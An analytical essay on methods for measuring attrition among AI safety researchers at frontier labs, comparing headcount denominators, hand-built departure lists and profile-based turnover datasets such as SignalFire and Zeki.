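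Defining safety staff by their main job resolves most part-time cases, since it includes a researcher who spends four-fifths of the week on safety but not one who spends a fifth. It still leaves open what work counts as safety. Kokotajlo's narrow group would suit a study of whether OpenAI was losing its ability to prepare for AGI, while a group closer to Kolter's 200 would suit a study of the company's whole safety effort.

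### Counting publications instead of people

Safety work can also be measured by what researchers publish, which avoids relying on job titles. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of each lab's publications that concern safety and how it changed over time. By this measure, OpenAI did better than its reputation suggested and was improving. The author warns against comparing the labs too closely, because DeepMind's publications came from an index of papers, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic came from their websites, and a company may be selective about what it features there.

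Publications are also a poor substitute for a headcount when the rules on publishing change. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and Miles Brundage cited constraints on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving. If a lab blocks safety papers, their share of its publications falls even if all the researchers stay. The share can also hold steady while researchers leave, because papers often come out months after the work is done, sometimes after an author has left.

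Lists of authors are more useful because they provide a fixed group that anyone can check. Obsolete looked up four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI at the time, five were still there in October 2024, a loss of roughly 30% a year over about five years. Obsolete warned that some people may have been counted more than once, so the true number could be below 29. The figure also can't stand in for attrition among safety staff, because at least three of the authors left to start Anthropic and not all the authors worked on safety.

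### When teams dissolve or merge

Some researchers count safety staff by adding up the members of safety teams. This works only while the teams stay in place, and OpenAI's teams have not.

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, for example, he told colleagues in an announcement reproduced by Obsolete that the Economic Research team, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist. The rest of AGI Readiness would join other teams, and some of its projects would go to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. An economist on the Economic Research team could have done the same job all year and still dropped out of a count of safety staff. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment sixteen months later, so someone who had followed the work there from AGI Readiness would have been on two dissolved safety teams without leaving the company.

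Kolter said during the trial that other teams were doing some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This is evidence that some of the work continued, but it doesn't show how many of the original researchers were doing it or how many had moved to jobs unrelated to safety.

In an invented example, a lab closes a safety team of 20 people. Four of them leave the company, ten join other safety teams and six move to product development.

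| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attrition rate (exits only) | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Loss to safety work (exits and moves to product) | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| Fall in the closed team's headcount | 20 of 20, or 100% |

All three results are correct, and a headline could present any of them as the share of safety staff the lab had "lost". Later departures can also be counted in different ways. If one of the six product developers resigns the following year, a count based on current jobs would leave that person out, while one that followed the original 20 would include a fifth exit. Following the original 20 is better for learning what became of the team, but counting by current job is better for a yearly rate, provided that the denominator also excludes the six.

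Merging safety staff into a larger division can make them impossible to count from outside. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke left. Suppose a lab moves 200 safety staff into a research division with 800 other people. An outsider working from the new organisation chart might count no safety staff, because no safety division exists, or 1,000, because the merged division is responsible for safety. To find the 200, the outsider would need to know what each person does. Tracking the people who were safety staff before the reorganisation avoids this problem but leaves out later hires.

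### The same 14 exits divided by 30, 100 and 200

Kokotajlo's 14 exits can produce very different rates. The first denominator below is his own. The second is close to the sum of his 30 and the 80 or more on Weng's team, allowing for some overlap. The third is Kolter's figure, which dates from 2026 and is probably too high for 2024. Treating the exits as spread over about eight months, from January to August 2024, and converting them to a yearly rate gives:

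| People who could have left | Share who left in eight months | Yearly attrition rate at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47% | 61% |
| 100 | 14% | 20% |
| 200 | 7% | 10% |

At the rate in the top row, the group would lose most of its members within a year. Few employers would worry about the rate in the bottom row, but the two lower rows are misleading because they add people to the denominator without adding those people's exits to the count. Kokotajlo was counting only people who worked on AGI safety. A group of 100 would include 70 others, some of whom would also have left during those eight months.

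If 10% of the others left, a number chosen only for illustration, the group of 100 would have seven more exits, for a total of 21, and the group of 200 would have 17 more, for a total of 31. The yearly rates would be about 30% and 22%. Both are still far below 61%, but the first is only about a third higher than the second, instead of twice as high. The table's rates of 20% and 10% are therefore lower bounds for the wider groups, and they are correct only if nobody outside AGI safety left.

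Kokotajlo's own denominator matches his count of exits, but he defined the group after many of its members had left, and he may have remembered colleagues who resigned in protest more readily than those who quietly stayed. Whether 14 exits from 30 people is too many to explain by chance also depends on the base rate of departures. Calculating a rate for the wider groups would require knowing how many other safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, a number neither Kokotajlo nor Kolter supplied.

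## Lists compiled name by name

Someone outside a lab can try to find departures that the press missed by checking staff one at a time. They start with a roster of people who worked at the lab on a known date and set a rule for whom to include, such as whether contractors count. They then look up each person's current job on LinkedIn, on personal websites and in the press, and readers send in corrections. The work is slow, but anyone who doubts an entry can check it.

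The roster is usually the hardest part to get because labs don't publish the names of their staff. In November 2023, a crisis at OpenAI produced such a list by accident.

### A staff letter as a roster

That month, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The business news site PYMNTS reported that more than 500 of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and the former president, Greg Brockman. Leaked copies of the letter had 505 signatures, then 667, then 702. The press reported a final count of 737.

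A LessWrong forum user called orthonormal realised that the leaked copies could serve as a staff list. Orthonormal suspected that people who had been slow to sign would not last long at OpenAI, and set up a prediction market where people could bet on how many employees who were not among the first 505 to sign would still work there a year later. Settling the bets required counting those who had stayed.

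Candidates for the count came from a public spreadsheet of OpenAI departures. Many of its entries were false, because people who had only customised a version of ChatGPT described themselves online as working at OpenAI. The compiler individually checked people whose names were not on the letter, but at first accepted the spreadsheet's entries for those whose names were. The count included only full-time employees, in any job from research to recruiting.

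By late September 2024, the tally had reached 56 exits:

| When they signed | People | Exits | Share who had left | Exits from in or near Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the first leak | 505 | 24 | 4.8% | 4 |
| Between the first and last leaks | 197 | 13 | 6.6% | 4 |
| Not by the last leak | 68 | 19 | 27.9% | 11 |
| All | 770 | 56 | 7.3% | 19 |

Nineteen people who left had not signed by the last leak, and 19 people left from Superalignment or close to it. The equal counts are a coincidence, and only 11 people are in both groups.

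The figure of 68 non-signers is 770 employees minus 702 signatories, and nobody has published their names. The compiler could look up any signatory, including those who stayed, but usually learned of non-signers only if they left. The total of 770 is also uncertain. It came from press reports that gave no source, and the compiler asked readers for better evidence. If OpenAI had 750 full-time employees, 19 exits would be 40% of 48 non-signers, and if it had 790, they would be 22% of 88.

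The roster also stops in November 2023. OpenAI had grown to about 1,700 people by the following autumn, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024), so nearly 1,000 of them had joined too late to be listed. The tally therefore measures how well OpenAI kept the staff it had in November 2023, and leaves out anyone who joined after the crisis and quit within months.

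### Exits the tally missed or counted wrongly

The compiler described the totals as lower bounds, and their growth supports this. An earlier count in 2024 found that seven of the 68 had left. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with Fortune that August raised the number to 11, and a more thorough search a month later raised it to 19.

Some of the new entries were for people who had left months earlier. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, had left in April, and a research engineer had left in March, according to the engineer's own job history, but the early count included neither. A chart of the tally over time would show a surge of exits in September, even though some of those people had left in the spring.

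For the people who signed, there is an independent check. Sherwood News gave the 702 names to Live Data Technologies, a company that tracks job changes through online profiles, and it found that 41 of them had left by September 2024. The hand count had 37. Those totals are close, but they don't reveal how many exits both searches missed. If the two searches were independent, the overlap between them would give an estimate:

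total exits ≈ exits found by the first search × exits found by the second ÷ exits found by both

If the two searches had 35 names in common, the estimate would be 37 × 41 ÷ 35, or about 43 exits. If they had only 25 in common, it would be about 61. Counting the overlap requires the names from both searches, and the estimate would probably still be too low, because both searches would tend to miss people with no online profile. Live Data couldn't check the 68 without their names, so the group with the highest share of exits has the weakest evidence.

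A lower bound also fails if the list includes people who don't belong on it. One commenter thought two of the 19 who hadn't signed had never been full-time employees. The compiler replied with the job titles and dates the two had given for themselves and asked why the commenter believed otherwise. Removing both would leave 17 exits out of 68, or 25%.

### Late signing as a sign of dissent

Time of signing is a poor measure of loyalty to Altman, though the compiler used it as a rough one. One commenter had heard that the shared document crashed and that adding names was slow, so a name could appear long after the person decided to sign. Another pointed out that the letter went round late at night. If the final total of 737 is right, 35 of the 68 people missing from the last leaked copy signed soon afterwards and 33 never did.

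Some who refused to sign agreed with much of the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI later fired, thought the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't ask for an independent replacement. Jan Leike didn't sign either, but publicly called for the board to resign. Ilya Sutskever had voted to remove Altman but signed before the first leak. Sorting staff by signature would class Sutskever as a loyalist and Leike as a dissenter, although both resigned in the same week.

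Signing is also weak evidence of support. Aschenbrenner said there was pressure to sign, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* that if staff signed to protect themselves, the near-unanimous result showed little about what they believed.

The compiler accepted that a missing signature proved nothing about any one person, but thought it very unlikely that so many of the small Superalignment team would sign late or not at all by chance. Some evidence supports this. Ten people wrote an OpenAI paper on using AI to interpret how language models work internally, and nine of them still worked at the company in November 2023. Five of those nine had signed, compared with about 90% of all staff.

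If safety staff were less likely to sign, the high share of exits among the 68 who didn't sign is harder to interpret. That group would have included unusually many safety staff, whose main team OpenAI closed in May 2024. Many of the 11 who left could have done so because of what happened to their work, whatever they thought of Altman.

### Whether safety exits are easier to find

The compiler cared about AI safety and heard about many departures through people who also cared about it. Kokotajlo's published interview added seven departures that the tally had missed, all by safety researchers. No former employee gave a similar account of departures among OpenAI's engineers or sales staff. The compiler noticed the problem immediately, writing that the lower bound was "very loose" because the new names came from a report about safety researchers.

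Suppose the tally found all 11 departures from in or near Superalignment among the 68, but only half of the others. There would then be 16 other exits instead of eight. The total would rise from 19 to 27, or 40% of the group, and the share of exits that came from safety work would fall from 58% to 41%. The tally would therefore have underestimated turnover and overestimated how much of it involved safety staff.

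The actual bias was probably smaller than that. The eight others include people in finance, recruiting and marketing, whom someone looking only for safety researchers is unlikely to have found. Among the signatories, Live Data's search of all 702 names found only four more exits than the hand count. The compiler also reported results that went against the original hunch. By September 2024 only 12% of the 265 people outside the first 505 had left, and the compiler admits on the market page to having been "overly pessimistic" about how many would go.

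### Nineteen names and Kokotajlo's 14

Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 people working on AGI safety had left OpenAI by August 2024, while the tally places 19 departures in or near Superalignment. Fortune or Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Exodus* had listed 15 of the 19 as departed safety researchers. The other four are Carroll Wainwright, O'Keefe, Sherry Lachman and a technical programme manager.

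The difference comes mostly from whom the compiler chose to include. The heading for those who hadn't signed covers "some policy/governance people" with apparently close ties to Superalignment, and the heading for those who had signed includes "close collaborators". O'Keefe worked on policy, and Lachman was OpenAI's head of social impact. The programme manager is one of the two people whose employment status the commenter questioned. Leaving out those three gives 16, which is within the rounding of "about 30" and "about 16". The tally also covers a slightly different period, starting in November 2023 and running a month longer.

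Seven of the 16 names entered the tally because Kokotajlo had reported them, so his figure and the tally were bound to be similar and don't count as two sources agreeing. The other nine names offer some independent support, because they show that a person working mainly from public information could find well over half as many safety exits as Kokotajlo reported from inside knowledge.

### Lists of safety departures since May 2024

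Most other lists have no roster and start from departures that are already public. In May 2024, the journalist Shakeel Hashim named seven people who had recently left OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* named the same people. Mowshowitz took Hashim's list, dropped O'Keefe and added Ryan Lowe, so the two lists have the same total but differ on two people. One reader recalled that O'Keefe and Kokotajlo had been on the same team, and thought a list should include both or neither.

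Mowshowitz compared the departures with the size of the Superalignment team, which Leike had put at about 20 people in an interview about six months earlier. Mowshowitz wrote that losing seven in six months seemed "like rather a lot". But the seven included Kokotajlo, who was probably not on the team, so dividing seven by 20 would mix two groups.

Mowshowitz also asked three chatbots to name the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety, and found that on average more than 70% of them had left. A reader objected that this figure had no baseline, and asked one of the chatbots, GPT-4o, for the ten people who had mattered most to AGI *capabilities*. Six of them had left, compared with eight of the ten on GPT-4o's safety list. The chatbots had also named several people who left years earlier, such as Dario Amodei, who cofounded Anthropic in 2021. Lists of a company's most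 famous researchers will contain many former employees whatever their field, because researchers take time to become famous and then get other offers.

Other lists have looser rules. In 2024, Gizmodo kept what it called a running list of "notable AI safety advocates" who had left OpenAI since Altman's dismissal. An advocate need not have a safety job, and the writer decides who is notable.

By 2026, the lists covered more labs but were no more precise. *The People Who Built These Systems Are Leaving Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an online database on AI governance, groups Mrinank Sharma with Zoë Hitzig, who objected to advertising, and with the founders who left xAI, whose departures it describes as "not directly safety-related". It argues that the concentration of departures sets them apart from normal turnover, but gives neither the number of people who could have left nor a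 normal rate of departure. A companion entry, *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026), is marked "verified", but confirming individual departures, such as Leike's resignation, can't establish that there were unusually many.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Case Studies* covers six named and 16 anonymous cases of people who raised concerns. Some of them stayed at their companies, so the entries should not be counted as exits. Unlike lists of departures, it provides evidence about worried staff who remained.

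No list of safety departures kept up through 2025 and 2026 seems to include both the names of the people who left and a written method. The lists from that period with the most detailed methods cover researchers of every kind, and a computer program compiled them.

### The same request, 14 moves or 51

Keenable is a service that searches thousands of web pages and writes up the results automatically. Within five days in late August 2026, it produced six lists in response to nearly identical requests for AI researchers who had moved from one frontier lab to another since January 2025. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) had 14 moves, *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* had 21, and *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* had 27. *Meta swept up a wave of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025* had 33, *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* had 41, and *Half of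 all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* had 51.

| Moves | Date | Labs covered | Some of the stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 August | Not defined | A "curated sample"; leaves out internal transfers |
| 21 | 24 August | Eight | Keeps moves whose month is unknown |
| 27 | 28 August | Nine | Drops unverifiable entries and product executives outside research |
| 33 | 27 August | Five | Drops nontechnical executives and people with no known destination |
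| 41 | 28 August | Seven | Drops the founding of new companies and moves dated only to a year |
| 51 | 27 August | Any developer of general-purpose frontier models | Includes research engineers and technical founders; accepts some second-hand reports |

The lists use different rules, which explains some of the variation in their totals, but not all of it. The list that covered five labs includes more moves than the one that covered nine.

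A clearer test came on 1 September, when Keenable answered an identically worded question twice. *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* and *The AI talent war* each covered eight labs, seven of which were in both, and both excluded policy and product roles. The first listed 21 moves and the second 46. The second included eight people who went from OpenAI to Meta in June 2025, three more than the first. Those three met the rules of both lists, so the first search must have either failed to find them or discarded them. Asking for more effort did not guarantee a longer list. A request on 2 September that added "Be extremely thorough" produced *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025*, while the same question without that instruction, asked three days later, produced *Meta AI's June–July 2025 raid dominates 64 frontier-lab researcher moves*.

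Incomplete lists can also reverse a conclusion. The list of 14 moves showed talent flowing out of the big labs and into OpenAI and Anthropic. A list of 32 moves, published two days later under the headline *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way*, showed it flowing into Meta. The shorter list had no moves before July 2025, so it left out the month when, according to the count of 51, ten researchers joined Meta.

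### How lists count people twice

Some of the longer lists count the same move more than once. *Meta's mid-2025 raid on OpenAI is the biggest corridor* lists 52 moves, but nine combinations of person and route appear two or three times because news stories gave different months for the same move. Its notes include this explanation. Merging the duplicates would leave between 34 and 43 moves. In another Keenable list, the program first counted Shengjia Zhao's appointment as Meta's chief scientist as a second move, then removed it.

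How to count other cases depends on what the list is for. Barret Zoph, a research executive, resigned from OpenAI in September 2024 and returned in January 2026 from a startup called Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph was leaving OpenAI again when Axios published *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) that June. An attrition rate should include both exits, because Zoph was an employee who could leave during each period. A study of how many of OpenAI's 2023 staff had left should count Zoph once, and would need a rule for the months when Zoph was back.

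These lists can also get dates wrong. Keenable's list of 1 September dates Zoph's first move to February 2025, when the new job became public, but Zoph had left OpenAI five months earlier. Anyone using the list to count exits from OpenAI in 2025 would include one from 2024.

When these lists are used to count safety departures, their omissions matter more than their duplicates. All of them include only people who joined another frontier lab. The list of 21 moves includes Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team, but a list with this rule would omit Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who moved to independent safety research, and anyone who quit the industry in protest. Several of the lists also exclude policy staff, which would probably have ruled out Kokotajlo. The lists are therefore especially likely to miss departures motivated by safety.

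### What a good list would contain

A good list would start from a dated roster. The staff letter is unusually complete, but it doesn't include people's jobs, so the tally can sort leavers by team but can't show how many safety staff there were at the start. The names on a lab's safety papers from a given year would make a smaller roster more clearly tied to safety work, though it would miss staff who don't publish.

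The compiler should write the inclusion rules before searching, including how to treat contractors, policy staff, internal moves and people who return. Each entry needs a source, the date the job ended and the date the news came out. Where possible, it should also record whether the person resigned or was dismissed, and where they went, with "no known destination" as an acceptable answer.

The list also has to include the people who stayed, with the date someone last confirmed they were still there, and the people whose status nobody could establish. Suppose that of 100 people on a list, 15 have left, 60 are still there and 25 can't be traced. The share who left is between 15% and 40%. Dropping the 25 would give 15 out of 75, or 20%, which is right only if the untraced people left at the same rate as the others.

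The prediction market's rules excluded people whose status was unknown. This might do little harm for the 702 signatories, since the compiler had every name and could look for people who stayed as well as people who left. It could badly distort the result for the other 68, whose names often became known because they left OpenAI. A count restricted to people of known status would include nearly all the leavers in that group but few of those who stayed.

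## Data from online professional profiles

Compiling a list of departures by hand requires a roster and a search for every person on it. Companies that collect online profiles can do both for thousands of employers at once, because people publish their job histories, mostly on LinkedIn. Someone whose profile lists a job at OpenAI with no end date counts as a current employee, and someone whose job there has an end date counts as an exit. Outsiders can therefore get both numbers needed for a turnover rate, exits and employees, from the same source.

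### From profiles to a turnover rate

*Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) explains in unusual detail how Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, processes online profiles. The company first collects profiles and removes suspected fakes, using signs such as missing dates, numbers in a name or too few connections for a senior job. It then merges profiles that seem to belong to the same person.

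The next step is to match each job to an employer, and mistakes here can greatly distort headcounts. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* gives the example of Railway, a San Francisco software company with about 30 employees. In July 2024, LinkedIn put its headcount at nearly 4,000 because it had matched the company with thousands of people who worked on railways, mostly in India.

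Famous companies also attract profiles from people who have never worked there. LinkedIn showed 839 employees at Anthropic that month, while People Data Labs counted 483 after removing incomplete or implausible profiles. People Data Labs sells a competing dataset, and it describes only about 120 low-quality profiles, a third of the difference. Some of the other missing profiles may have belonged to real employees who had filled in very little.

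Profiles that falsely claim a job at a lab make retention look better, because nobody adds an end date to them. If a lab hires 100 people and 30 leave within two years, its two-year retention rate is 70%. Adding 20 false profiles that never change would raise the measured rate to 90 out of 120, or 75%.

Software then sorts the job titles into occupations. Revelio Labs uses each title, the job description, and the person's skills and earlier jobs to find the closest match in a US government list of occupations. It publishes results only for broad groups of occupations, which would not separate safety researchers from programmers and data scientists.

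The start and end dates come from the profiles, which people often update late. To correct for this, Revelio Labs compares old snapshots of a company's workforce with newer ones to learn how many departures were missing at first, and uses that to estimate how many are still missing from the latest snapshot. It also gives extra weight to people in occupations where fewer workers have profiles, and scales its headcounts to match those in listed companies' annual reports. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't had to file such reports because they are private, so there is less to check their headcounts against.

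These corrections suit whole industries better than small teams. The headcounts and exits in Revelio Labs' company data are partly estimates, so they can be fractions, and nobody could match an adjusted figure of 3.4 exits to a list of names.

Finally, the company divides the year's exits, excluding moves within the same employer, by the average headcount. Lightcast's *Annual Turnover Rate Methodology* divides by the latest headcount instead, which makes turnover look lower at fast-growing companies. It describes the result as "directional" rather than exact.

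### How accurate the profiles are

Profile data cover AI labs better than they cover most employers. Revelio Labs has profiles for about 65% of the US workforce, with especially good coverage in information technology, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). Younger people and larger, more established companies are also over-represented.

Data collected from public profiles leaves out people whose profiles outsiders can't see. *Linked Employer–Employee Data from XING and the Mannheim Enterprise Panel* (Breithaupt, Hottenrott and colleagues, 2024) uses 46 million job entries from XING, a German career network, obtained with the owner's help. Only about 31 million belonged to users with public profiles, so collecting only public pages would have missed about a third of the entries. The researchers could match only 47% of all entries to a German business register, partly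 because they rejected doubtful matches. Matching should be easier for a few well-known AI labs, but the hidden profiles would still be missing.

Even prominent staff can be late to update their profiles. Jackson named two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in 2026, had not updated LinkedIn since working at Tesla, according to the newsletter post *All at One Company*. A count based only on LinkedIn would have missed all three moves.

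People can also edit a job title on their profile long after leaving the job. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly versions of US LinkedIn profiles from 2020 to 2026. It found that 19.7% of established users had edited the title or description of a job they had already left, and in technology nearly one in three had. The typical edit came more than four years after the person left. As a result, searching 2026 profiles for AI terms overstated by around 30% how many people had described their jobs that way in 2022. The study didn't look at safety terms, but a search for people who worked on "alignment" in 2023 could overcount them in the same way.

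Profile data track trends in turnover better than they measure its level. Revelio Labs' profile-based attrition rates rise and fall with those in the US government's survey of employers but are consistently lower, partly because the survey's definition also includes temporary jobs and moves between a company's workplaces. Revelio also acknowledges that profiles are more likely to miss "silent exits" into unemployment, retirement or caring for family. Comparing a lab's profile-based rate with the government's figure would therefore make the lab's turnover look too low, so it would be better to use profile data for both.

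The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* (2026) independently compared Revelio Labs' estimates of monthly US job growth with official ones from 2022 to 2025. The two series had a correlation of 0.69, but Revelio Labs' estimate was within 25% of the official figure in only 22.9% of months. This is a harder test than estimating a year's turnover, because monthly job growth is a small difference between two very large totals.

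There is also indirect evidence that turnover figures based on profiles are not mostly noise. Li, Lourie and colleagues (2022) found that companies with higher turnover on their employees' profiles tended to have worse financial results in the following quarter.

None of these studies compared individual profiles with payroll records, which would show how many exits the profiles miss. The closest check for a frontier lab is Live Data Technologies' analysis of OpenAI's staff letter, but it only compared profile data with a hand count that also relied on public information.

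### SignalFire's retention rates

The most widely quoted retention figures for AI labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It uses a database of more than 650 million people to find startups and help them recruit, and promotes the database as an advantage over other investors. It measured the share of employees who were still at each company at the end of their second year:

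| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly attrition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column uses the conversion for cohorts, 1 − √R, which assumes that people leave at the same rate in both years. The rates may differ; for example, if only 10% of OpenAI's new staff left in their first year, about 26% of the rest must have left in their second.

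Jackson describes the cohort as people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes them as "employees hired over the last two years", which can't be right because most of those people could not yet have stayed for two years.

The cohort also excludes some of the best-known departures. Ilya Sutskever cofounded OpenAI in 2015, so his resignation did not affect the 67% figure. Someone who joined in March 2021 and resigned with him in May 2024 would count as retained because they had already completed two years. The figures describe how often fairly new staff left, so a lab could do well on them while losing many of its most experienced researchers.

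SignalFire gives the percentages but not the number of people they are based on. Anthropic had 85 staff in early 2023, so its cohort probably had around 100 people. In a group that small, chance alone could easily move the retention rate by eight points in either direction, which corresponds to yearly attrition of 6% to 15%. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is therefore too small to mean much, but the 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), reporting on a later SignalFire study, noted that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was difficult to assess because both companies were small and had short histories.

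Meta's 64% retention rate covers the whole company, because its AI lab had no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI, which had existed for only part of the period, and warned that the dates on profiles could be wrong or incomplete. If one in ten departures did not show up on profiles, OpenAI's retention rate would fall from 67% to 63%, and its yearly attrition would rise from 18% to 20%.

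SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. These ratios show which way people moved between two companies but not how many left, because eight moves against one gives the same ratio as 80 against ten.

### Zeki's arrivals and departures

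A newer analysis covers only technical staff. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people at ten companies using public information compiled in August 2026. The analysis covers research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. Nolan warned that it could undercount people in the jobs it covers. Zeki has a commercial interest in seeming reliable, and in a press release, *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), it called its data on technical talent "the most accurate" ever created.

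Zeki reported the ratio of hires to departures at each company. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Technical headcount grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind.

The ratio is easy to mistake for a measure of how many people leave, but it depends just as much on hiring. Suppose a lab starts the year with *H* people and has *E* exits. With a ratio of *r*, it hires *rE* people, so its headcount rises by *rE* − *E*. If *g* is its growth as a share of opening headcount, then

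gH = (r − 1)E

and dividing both sides by (*r* − 1)*H* gives

exits ÷ opening headcount = g ÷ (r − 1)

Exits come to 21% of opening headcount at OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7) and 7% at Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21). If OpenAI had the same ratio of 4.7 but grew by only 20%, its exits would be 4% of opening headcount.

DeepMind's falling ratio of hires to exits could reflect slower hiring, more exits or both. A lab that loses 10% of its opening headcount every year has a ratio of 12 if it grows by 110% and a ratio of 2 if it grows by 10%. Combining DeepMind's average growth of 27% with its latest ratio of 2 would give an annual exit rate of 27%, but this estimate is very sensitive to rounding. A ratio of 1.8 would give 34%, and a ratio of 2.2 would give 23%. Small errors matter much less at Anthropic, where changing the ratio from 22 to 20 raises the estimate only from 7% to 8%.

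More seriously, the growth rates and ratios cover different periods. Zeki's growth rates are yearly averages since 2022, while the ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic are for 2025. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by 50% in 2025 instead of 97%, its exits would be 11% of opening headcount, not 21%. The formula also assumes that nobody enters or leaves the group without changing employer. But Zeki excludes managers, so a researcher promoted to manager leaves the group without leaving the lab.

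The result also changes with the denominator:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exits ÷ opening headcount (Zeki) | 21% | 7% |
| Exits ÷ average headcount (Zeki) | 14% | 4% |
| Exits ÷ closing headcount (Zeki) | 10% | 3% |
| Yearly attrition of cohort (SignalFire) | 18% | 11% |

Zeki's 21% for OpenAI is close to SignalFire's 18% partly by accident. The 21% is based on opening headcount, which leaves out everyone who joined during the year, even though some of them may be among the exits. Average headcount is a fairer base for a company that nearly doubles in size, and it puts Zeki's estimates below SignalFire's for both labs. The two firms also studied different people. SignalFire's figures include all jobs and follow people hired by early 2023, while Zeki's cover technical staff in 2025.

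Late profile updates may also explain part of the difference. New employees often announce a job at a frontier lab quickly, while people who leave without another job lined up have less reason to edit their profiles. If Zeki found every hire but only three-quarters of the exits, the true exit rates would be a third higher than measured. People in SignalFire's cohort had more time to update their profiles, although the latest of them had completed two years only a few months before the report came out.

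Both sources show higher turnover at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but the size of the gap differs. OpenAI's rate is 1.7 times Anthropic's in SignalFire's data and more than three times as high in Zeki's, using average headcount. Both sources rely on public information, so they could share some errors.

Zeki also compared the specialities of people joining and leaving DeepMind. Nolan reports that 19.2% of the people who left over the past year specialised in language models and related systems, against 15.6% of those who joined, and calls this a "net loss". But DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left. At that ratio, 100 exits would include 19 of these specialists and 200 hires would include 31, so DeepMind would have gained 12. The same mistake would be easy to make with safety staff, because their share of departures could exceed their share of hires while their number was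 growing.

In Zeki's data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A list of only the moves between these labs would miss the other 40%, who went elsewhere.

### Why safety staff are hard to identify

Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2023 that the company didn't want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to Business Insider's *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. BestHub, a site of uncertain reliability, reports that 80% of Anthropic's engineers have this title. A safety researcher and a product engineer can therefore look identical in the data, and Zeki's method puts them in the same group.

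Searching job descriptions for words such as "safety" or "alignment" would find some of the safety staff, but probably not a representative sample. Bloom and colleagues found that people edited the entries for their earlier jobs more often in the six months before changing employers. They may well improve the entry for their current job at the same time. Suppose a lab has 30 safety staff and six leave. If all six mentioned safety in their job descriptions, but only half of the 24 who stayed did, a search would find six exits among 18 people, and the attrition rate would appear to be 33% instead of 20%.

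Internal moves can instead cause an undercount of safety departures. A dataset that classified people by their current job would have dropped Joaquin Quiñonero Candela from OpenAI's safety staff when he changed his LinkedIn title to "intern", so it would not count his exit as a safety departure if he later resigned.

It can also be unclear which employer a person has left. LinkedIn includes the staff of subsidiaries in the parent company's headcount, while People Data Labs counts them separately. A safety researcher who moved from DeepMind to another part of Google would count as an exit if the data treated DeepMind as a separate company, but not if it covered Google as a whole. After SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, anyone who changed "xAI" to "SpaceX" on their profile could have appeared to leave while staying in the same job.

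People can also hide or delete their profiles. A data company that keeps old snapshots may still have the last public version, which would show the person working at the lab. If the company uses only current profiles, the person disappears from the cohort. Suppose 30 of 100 new employees leave and ten of those 30 delete their profiles. Current profiles would then show 70 of 90 people still employed, a retention rate of 78% instead of 70%. Nobody has measured whether safety staff are more likely than their colleagues to hide their profiles.

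### Datasets that come close

No published profile dataset appears to separate safety staff from other employees and report how many leave. The nearest is Revelio Labs' *Self-Regulation in AI*, which used profiles in November 2023 to look for AI ethics teams. It found that fewer than 20% of companies investing in AI had such a team, and that fewer than 5% of companies with large AI teams had more than five ethics specialists. It counted teams and staff but not departures. Ethics teams also do different work from that of many safety researchers, who may study how to keep a model under human control.

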